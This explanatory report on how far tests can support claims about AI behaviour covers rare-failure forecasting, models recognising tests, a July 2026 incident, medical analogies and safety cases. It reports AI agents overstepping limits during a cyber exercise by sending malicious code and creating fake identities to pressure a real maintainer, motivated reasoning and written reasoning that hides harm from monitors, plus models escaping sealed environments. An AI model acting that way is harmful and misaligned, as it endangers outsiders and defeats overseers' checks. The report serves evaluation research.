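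4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The model would therefore give a harmful answer to the worst of 100,000 queries about once in 60 attempts, although it might never have given one in the tests.

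The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution the sample comes from. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern is the Gumbel distribution. This assumption concerns only the statistics of the queries, so it doesn't require knowing why the model answers some of them.

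The researchers tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, instead of sampling many answers.

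The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries instead of the most extreme ones.

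Each forecast depends on only ten queries, so a different random sample can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. The method also needs a gradual trend, and a failure triggered only by a date, as in ARC's 2032 example, might not show one.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

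Developers used to attribute many failures after deployment to misleading cues in the training data. In one case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Training on such images favours networks that use the marks, because using them improves the test score.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data held out for testing. Some of these models may have learned what the developer intended and others a shortcut. Their test scores don't show which is which, and chance may decide which one the developer gets.

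D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training models repeatedly and changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to reveal particular weaknesses. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

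D'Amour and colleagues describe success on held-out data as a "behavioral guarantee", but only about average performance on future data from the same distribution. Stress tests can widen the scope in three ways:

- Comparing results for different groups, such as patients with different skin types.
- Changing the whole test set, for example by adding noise to the images or collecting them with another instrument.
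- Altering one input at a time to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The bank could change only the customer's name in an e-mail and compare the drafts.

Someone has to think of each of these changes beforehand. The bank also has to repeat the stress tests whenever it retrains its model, even with the same procedure, because the new model may differ from the old one in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal.

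### What past decisions imply about a new setting

Even unlimited observations of an AI system in one setting may not determine what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much such observations can tell us about the system's behaviour in a new setting. They assume that the system has an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the observed setting, and that the system chooses the action that this model predicts will work best.

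In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure has two levels. Among the familiar patients:

- 40% have the first level. A works for half of them and B for all of them.
- 60% have the second level. Each treatment works for a third of them.

Overall, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which moves everyone to the first level. The AI may not still choose B, because the patients who were naturally at the first level may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness, that also affect how well the treatments work. Bellot and colleagues constructed two internal models that match exactly on the familiar patients but differ on the new ones.

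| Setting | A works for | B works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients, both internal models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first internal model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second internal model | 80% | 40% | A |

Past behaviour sets some limits on what the AI could expect. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had the first level. Among them, A works for half, or 20% of all patients, and B works for everyone, or 40% of all patients. Nobody knows what the AI expects for the other 60%, so in its internal model A could work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B for 40% to 100%. B could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

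If 90% of the familiar patients had the first level, A could work for 45% to 55% of patients and B for 90% to 100%, so the AI would certainly choose B, as predicted. Past behaviour reveals more about how an AI will act in a new setting when that setting is closer to situations observers have already seen.

Bellot and colleagues also proved that if a shift is completely unspecified, past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Observing the AI in several settings narrows the range. Allowing for small errors in its beliefs widens the range, which in the example then runs from 55 points worse to 88 points better. The range also widens if the AI pursues a goal that only resembles the one observers can measure. Real language models may lack a consistent internal model, or may not always choose the best option according to it, so they are probably harder to predict than the AI in the example.

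Knowledge of causes can narrow the range again. If doctors knew that fitness and similar traits didn't affect both blood pressure and recovery, and the AI took this into account, fewer internal models would remain possible. A correct mechanistic explanation could also narrow the range by showing which internal model the AI uses. A wrong explanation might rule out the model the AI actually uses, and people would then be more confident in the prediction than the observations justify.

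### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only the 1,000 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is therefore 3 in 1,000, not 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on that rate. Anthropic's steering experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that recognising a test can have a large effect on a model's behaviour.

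Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. This measure can miss many cases. In tests that AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, the model raised the possibility that its task was an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it correctly identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the question itself, which could prompt a thought the model hadn't had while working.

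Models may also believe that their surroundings are simulated, without thinking that anyone is testing their alignment. A model that believes this may do things that it wouldn't do to real people, so it could behave worse in tests than in real use. AISI found that in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models tested.

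A model's belief that it is in a simulation can be wrong. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol reports signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of traffic from real use inside the company. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as one reason for evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. Another reason was that Mythos 5 had recently attacked a real person while calling him a simulated one.

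### The incident of July 2026

In late July, AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

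Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs (21%). This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do so elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, although the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

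Earlier tests had given some warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to weak operational security and to two tendencies that previous system cards had described: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

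The tests had not shown how far these tendencies could go. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three other incidents and a fourth that the company found later. In each, a Claude model gained access to real systems during an exercise that the instructions described as an offline simulation. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty exercise with no permitted solution.

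### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim". They also added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and that the internet was real.

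The researchers started the model from each edited summary, then either let it continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, so none of those actions reached the real internet.

The added facts changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. With about four of them, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs. The rule of three also works in reverse here. If the model stopped in more than about 11% of such runs, 25 attacks in a row would have less than a 5% chance. (With so few runs, the exact formula gives 11% instead of 3/25, or 12%.)

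When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, far fewer than with the facts alone. That is still a high failure rate for an explicit prohibition, although developers would normally put one in the model's main instructions rather than in a summary of its own work.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Still, the result shows that what a model says about an action when asked is weak evidence of whether it will take that action during a long task.

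### How newer models behaved

To see whether the incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The researchers also read the reasoning in the remaining runs to find out why the models had stopped.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
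| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

By the rule of three, the clean results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 give upper limits of 0.6% and 1%. Since there were only 100 different challenges, 3% is a more cautious figure for both. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, such as a failed attempt to open an account, so it might attack where there are fewer of them. In the replays of the original incident, which began with the attack already prepared, GPT-5.5 often went ahead and Opus 5.5 never did. The models behaved this differently despite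 having the same score on the other test, as D'Amour and colleagues' work would lead one to expect.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also recognised alignment tests much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Among the OpenAI models, the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. Astra usually wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate on the real internet may be lower than the 32% measured. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when it ran out of space for text.

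### Written reasoning as an explanation

Most of what researchers know about the models' reasons comes from the reasoning the models write before they act. This text is a model's explanation of its own behaviour and, like a researcher's explanation, it may not accurately describe the model's computation. The BEAVER tests on code had already shown that written reasoning can be a poor guide to the final answer.

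Mythos 5 explained the attack by saying that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If this belief had caused the attack, facts that changed the belief should have stopped it. The replays are evidence against that explanation, but they may not refute it, because the belief could have returned. In the runs with all 16 facts, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The belief may have helped it continue, but seems to have depended partly on what the task required.

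In the models' answers, Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was simulated. The most common cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many real programmers use such files. Another argued circularly that because the exercise must have a solution and attacking the maintainer was the only way left, the designers must control the maintainer. Mythos 5 also treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the test took place that year. It used such arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lack the information about training to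 confirm it.

Many developers use AI systems to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. A guarantee that such a monitor will catch serious misbehaviour depends on the reasoning revealing it. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit thoughts about harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. They also report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

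Training can make the written reasoning even less reliable. If developers reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, it may learn to hide its actual reasons. Anthropic tries to avoid doing this, but in spring 2026 it found that configuration errors had caused some training runs to reward or penalise the reasoning. In April, it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in December that newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

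Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident without it, and when they compared GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping with its behaviour in the replays, the reasons fit. Without such a comparison, an observer can't tell whether a stated reason is the real one.

### Extending a result beyond the tests

A test can show that a model is able to do something even if no one can explain how the model does it. A single attack disproves the claim that Mythos 5 never attacks outsiders, whatever the model believed about the maintainer. Tests can also put an upper bound on how often a failure occurs under the tested conditions, and a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues can extend the result to rarer queries of the same kind.

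A claim about how a model will behave under different conditions needs further support. Controlling those conditions can provide it, even without a theory of the model's internals. For example, Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default. An agent without a connection can't write to a maintainer, whether or not it believes that the maintainer is real. This guarantee depends on the barrier rather than the model, and barriers can fail. In another incident that summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw.

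Knowing how training produces a behaviour may also give developers a reason to expect good behaviour in situations they haven't tested. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the version without this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. If cheating during training is a cause of such attacks, removing opportunities to cheat gives developers some reason to expect better behaviour. Anthropic doesn't think cheating during training is the only cause, so removing those opportunities can't guarantee that attacks won't happen.

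A mechanistic explanation could settle questions that these reasons leave open, such as whether Opus 5.5 holds back because it recognises a test or would hold back anyway. Both possibilities fit its clean record equally well, but they imply different behaviour after release. A developer might rely on such an explanation to infer from the record that the model would also hold back in ordinary use. If the explanation then proved wrong, the clean runs would still be evidence, but only about the conditions in which AISI had tested the model.

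## Medicines whose explanations failed, and the comparison with AI

Doctors often prescribe a drug because it worked in trials, although nobody is sure how it works, and sometimes the accepted explanation loses its support. Writers on AI cite medicine both for and against relying on systems that nobody can explain. Antidepressants and a group of heart drugs show why both sides can use the example.

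### Antidepressants and the serotonin theory

Serotonin is a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. In the 1960s, researchers suggested that a lack of it might cause depression. SSRIs, a widely used class of antidepressants, seem to fit this theory because they are thought to slow the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells.

Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *The serotonin theory of depression*, reviewed 17 studies, most of which summarised earlier research. Their main findings included:

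- People with and without depression had similar levels of a breakdown product of serotonin in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The larger of two overlapping analyses covered 1,002 people.
- In a study of 115,257 people, depression was no more common among those with a particular variant of the gene for the protein that removes serotonin.
- A drink that is thought to lower serotonin had no effect on the mood of most healthy volunteers, though it slightly lowered mood in a group of 75 people with a family history of depression.

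They concluded that there is no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes depression or even accompanies it.

Thirty-five psychiatrists and neuroscientists disagreed in *A leaky umbrella has little value* (Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues, 2023). They point out that the same drink had a large effect on people who had recovered from depression and were not taking antidepressants. Their mood fell by 1.9 standard deviations on average, or by about 1.1 without one unusual result. Moncrieff and colleagues list the 1.9 figure in a table, but their text describes the effect in people with a diagnosis of depression as slight. Jauhar and colleagues also cite evidence that people with depression have lower blood levels of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin. The idea that depression is simply a lack of serotonin has little support, but a wider role for serotonin is disputed rather than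 refuted.

The evidence that antidepressants work comes from clinical trials, not from theories of how they work. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 522 trials with 116,477 patients. It counted patients as responding if their score on a depression scale fell by at least half, usually over about eight weeks. All 21 drugs did better than placebo, with odds of responding between 1.37 and 2.13 times as high. If 40% of patients respond to placebo, those ratios imply that 48% to 59% respond to the drugs. The average difference in symptoms was 0.30 standard deviations, so a typical patient on a drug would have milder symptoms than about 62% of patients on placebo.

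The benefit is modest, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. Cipriani and colleagues rated only 18% of the trials as having a low risk of bias. Drug companies funded 78% of them, and smaller and older trials showed larger effects. But none of these weaknesses concerns serotonin. The investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo and compared their scores, which would be the same whatever Moncrieff and colleagues had found.

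Borgogna and Aita (2022), in *Is the serotonin hypothesis dead?*, call the serotonin theory the primary justification for prescribing SSRIs. Many doctors may have explained their prescriptions this way, but the trials justify short-term use without the theory. Jauhar and colleagues even reason in the opposite direction, citing the success of SSRIs as evidence that serotonin plays a role.

Moncrieff and colleagues mention two other possible explanations of that success. The drugs may dull emotions in general, or they may amplify the placebo effect. Patients who notice side effects may realise they are taking a real drug, which raises their hopes. In Cipriani and colleagues' data, patients on almost all the drugs were more likely than those on placebo to drop out because of side effects. If raised hopes account for much of the benefit, the trials have overestimated how much the drugs' chemistry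 helps, whether or not the serotonin theory is right.

The theory mattered more for claims the trials didn't cover. Someone who believes depression is a lasting chemical deficiency might conclude that patients should take the drugs for years. Trials of about eight weeks can't support that conclusion, so the theory's failure weakens it much more.

### Heart drugs that did what doctors expected

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation in the late 1980s.

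According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and recorded their heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo. They had therefore confirmed in each of them that a drug had the expected effect on the heartbeat. They stopped testing two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, when they saw how many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count of deaths.

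| Outcome after an average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats and non-fatal cardiac arrests, preliminary count | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, preliminary count | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

By the final count, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them.

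The doctors reasoned that the drugs would reduce the extra beats, and that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The first claim was correct. The second relied on a correlation, and the extra beats might only have been a sign of a damaged heart. This would explain why the drugs didn't help, but more patients died, so the drugs must also have done something harmful that the doctors' explanation left out.

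The investigators didn't know what that was. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*, a later study of similar drugs, suggests an interaction with poor blood supply to the heart. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after one type of heart attack and by only 1.7 after another, which seems to fit poor blood supply better than scarring.

Researchers call a measurement like the number of extra beats a surrogate outcome, because it stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. AI developers can also mistake a surrogate for the outcome that matters. Suppose the bank's engineers train its model to keep the activity of certain neurons low because they believe these neurons cause leaks of account numbers. Confirming that the activity is low doesn't show that the model leaks less. The engineers still have to count leaks, and the training may have changed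 something else that makes leaks more common.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much mechanisms should count. In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both a correlation between the supposed cause and the effect and a mechanism that can account for it. By contrast, evidence-based medicine, the dominant approach to judging treatments, ranks trials far above laboratory evidence about mechanisms. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues argue in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013) that the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

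Williamson (2019) defends the thesis in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* by listing the many ways a correlation can mislead, such as chance, bias or an unknown common cause. For example, two large studies found that the heaviest users of mobile phones had higher rates of certain cancers. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, didn't consider the link established, partly because the evidence for a mechanism was weak.

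CAST is not an objection to the thesis, because the thesis requires a correlation with the outcome as well as a mechanism. Treatments that work although nobody knows how are a greater challenge. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) points out that people used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and that the mechanism of general anaesthesia is still poorly understood.

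Howick also describes a case in which both kinds of evidence seemed to agree and were probably wrong. Studies of medical records suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease, and researchers had a plausible account of how oestrogen would do this. A large randomised trial then found more deaths from heart disease among women taking the hormones. In the earlier studies, women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. The hormones can hardly have prevented homicides, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Williamson could reply that those studies never established the right kind of correlation, because his thesis requires researchers to allow for such differences.

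Williamson replies to the aspirin example that the thesis requires evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Enough good trials can provide that evidence by ruling out the other explanations of a correlation. Howick finds this circular because the trials have then already established that the treatment works, so inferring an unknown mechanism adds nothing.

On this reading, the thesis requires very little of an AI system, because nobody doubts that some mechanism links a network's inputs to its outputs. It remains uncertain whether the mechanism that produced good behaviour in tests will also operate on new inputs.

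### Extending results to new patients

Medicine has the same uncertainty about new patients, and here Williamson makes a stronger case for mechanisms. The people in a trial are almost never the same as those who will receive the treatment. He argues that extending a result from one group to another requires evidence that similar mechanisms operate in both, and gives examples from IARC's work on whether chemicals cause cancer:

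- *Benzo[a]pyrene.* No study had measured people's exposure to this chemical and their rates of cancer. But IARC concluded that it causes cancer in humans, because it does so in animals and there was excellent evidence that the mechanism is similar.
- *d-Limonene.* This causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not extend the result to humans.
- *DEHP.* In 2000, IARC lowered its rating of the risk to humans from this chemical, which causes liver tumours in rats and mice, because the known mechanism didn't seem relevant to people. By 2011, researchers had found other pathways, some of them relevant to humans, and IARC raised the rating again.

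DEHP is the closest parallel to an AI guarantee that depends on a mechanistic explanation. The animal results hadn't changed, and the mechanism described in 2000 may well have been real. But IARC's conclusion that people were at less risk than rats also depended on DEHP having no other way of causing cancer, so an incomplete explanation was enough to undermine the conclusion.

Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete in this way, which is partly why Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, are sceptical of using it to extrapolate results. Drugs can also have opposite effects in different patients, and Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Williamson replies that researchers can sometimes show two mechanisms are similar without knowing all their details, and that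 only an understanding of mechanisms can explain the opposite effects.

The results on the heart drugs and antidepressants raise the same difficulty. The CAST investigators wrote that they didn't know whether their findings applied to other patients. Treatment guidelines nevertheless advised against flecainide and related drugs for patients with many other heart diseases, although *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that there were no relevant data. For children and adolescents with depression, Cipriani and colleagues write that fluoxetine is probably the only antidepressant that might reduce symptoms. They suggest that depression may have different causes at different ages, but also note that there are fewer trials in young people, which may have different flaws.

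### Accuracy, explanation and the regulation of AI

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended AI systems that make accurate diagnoses nobody can explain, arguing that doctors already make many decisions of this kind. London also argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verifying that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it does so.

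Antidepressants fit this argument well, and so does CAST, where the doctors' explanation was misleading and counting deaths revealed the harm. But measured accuracy applies only to the conditions tested, as with the skin-lesion network that relied on doctors' ink marks.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, draw the opposite lesson from medicine and car safety, arguing that regulators can rely on tests only if a causal theory links the results to later performance. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, for example, physics gives regulators reason to expect the same at lower speeds. In drug trials, biological theory helps investigators decide which patients to include, so that the results apply to similar patients later. Deep learning has no such theory, because a network may rely on any pattern that helps it during training.

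Their example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it on three dangerous requests and three safe ones. The word "help" appears in all the dangerous requests and none of the safe ones, so a toy that only looks for this word passes. That toy would still answer the request "provide instructions for building a bomb", which doesn't contain the word. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that it is currently impossible to know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave in future. They propose that people should approve high-risk decisions, and that developers of lower-risk systems should define the possible failures and warn users about them.

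This conclusion is too strong when the toy is used in ways that resemble the tests. If the regulator drew thousands of requests at random from those children make, some dangerous ones would probably lack the word "help", and the toy would fail. If a toy passed, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its failure rate for similar requests, and this wouldn't require any theory of how the toy works. Drug trials also rely heavily on random assignment, which is why the antidepressant results didn't depend on the serotonin theory.

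Stanovsky and colleagues have a stronger case when conditions of use differ from those of the tests. Even then, the causal theory has to be right. The doctors who expected heart drugs to save lives had a theory linking a test result to later survival. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulators work with the best available theory, not a perfect one, but CAST shows how dangerous it can be to rely on a plausible theory before testing it against the outcome.

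### How AI systems differ from drugs

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, because knowing could affect the results. The drug itself can't react to the trial, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, so evaluators have to hide the test from the model.

Patients also share much of their biology, so doctors have some reason to expect that a drug that helped thousands of people will help the next one. The difference between the two types of heart attack in CAST shows how wrong this expectation can be. Researchers know much less about which prompts a language model handles in the same way.

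In other respects, AI is easier to study. Doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so they have to compare groups. Researchers can run the same model twice from the same starting point and change only one thing, as AISI did when it replayed the attack on the software maintainer. They can also record every activation. If Williamson is right that it's sometimes possible to show two mechanisms are similar without knowing their details, researchers might be able to check whether a model processes new prompts much as it processed the tested ones, without first explaining what each part does. The DEHP case suggests that such a comparison could still give the wrong answer if it leaves out one relevant pathway.

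Flecainide is the same molecule today as it was in 1989, so the CAST results still apply to it. Test results for an AI model go out of date much sooner because developers update their models often.

Models also have to withstand people who look for ways to make them fail. A side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 doesn't become more common because people hear about it. But if one prompt in 10,000 makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, whoever finds such a prompt can publish it, and anyone who wants the instructions can then use it every time.

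## Safety cases and approval decisions for AI systems

Every time a developer updates a model, someone has to decide again whether the evidence is good enough to justify using the model. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out the reasons for such decisions in safety cases, and some AI developers have begun to do the same. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

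### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this assistant is safe enough to answer the bank's customers", and divides it into narrower claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the evidence is 10,000 tests without a leak and the claim is that the assistant leaks account numbers in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 e-mails, the argument is that the test e-mails are a random sample of real ones, which a reviewer can reject even if they accept the test results.

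Assurance engineers can record a doubt as a defeater, attached to the claim, argument or evidence it challenges. The developer may answer it with new evidence, narrow the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk. If the defeater stands, reviewers work upwards, checking whether each higher claim has enough other support. If one does, the problem goes no further. Otherwise the top claim loses its justification, and whoever approved the system has to reconsider.

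*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that control measures would stop it, that it could cause one but is trustworthy, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Tests and control measures can support the first two arguments. Mechanistic explanations matter most for arguing that a system is trustworthy, because a capable model may behave well in tests for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

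### Removing one finding

Suppose the bank's assistant can now look up accounts as well as write e-mails. The top claim is that in its first year it will not send one customer's account number to another. The bank will approve the assistant only if its doubt about this claim is below 1%. The safety case has three supports:

- *Tests.* The assistant answered 10,000 test e-mails without a leak.
- *Limits.* It can open only the account of the customer whose e-mail it is answering.
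- *An interpretability finding.* Researchers report that a group of neurons stops account numbers from reaching the draft.

The bank's engineers put the chance that each support is misleading at 10% for the tests, 5% for the limits (the permission software may have a bug) and 20% for the finding. If the supports are independent, and the top claim can be false only when all three are misleading, the doubt about that claim is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1%. Researchers then refute the finding. Without it, the doubt rises to 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, five times higher but still acceptable. The reviewers record the refutation as a defeater and leave the approval in place.

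Now suppose the finding was instead that the assistant doesn't distinguish test e-mails from real ones. This isn't direct evidence about leaks, but it was the bank's reason to believe the tests. The engineers think the tests have a 5% chance of misleading them if the finding is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. They consider the finding 80% likely to be right, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 16%. Multiplying by the 5% for the limits gives a doubt of 0.8%, so the bank approves the assistant. When the finding is refuted, the doubt rises to 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%, and the approval no longer meets the bank's standard.

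| What the finding supported | Doubt about the top claim at first | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim directly | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| The tests | 0.8% | 3% |

In both cases the refutation only undercuts the argument, and the test results haven't changed. A diagram with three separate boxes under the top claim would hide the difference between the cases, and a reviewer who relied on it might think the doubt was still 0.5% when it was 3%.

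The bank can repair the second case without a new theory of the assistant. If an independent audit of the permission software lowers the chance of a bug from 5% to 1%, the doubt falls to 0.60 × 0.01, or 0.6%. The bank could also collect evidence from real e-mails by letting the assistant draft replies to customers for a month while an employee checks each draft.

### What developers argue now

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable. Its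 first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection that change at each stage. During research, models run in sealed environments without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test this isolation. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. OpenAI adds alignment tests and close monitoring for staff use, and safeguards against misuse for public release.

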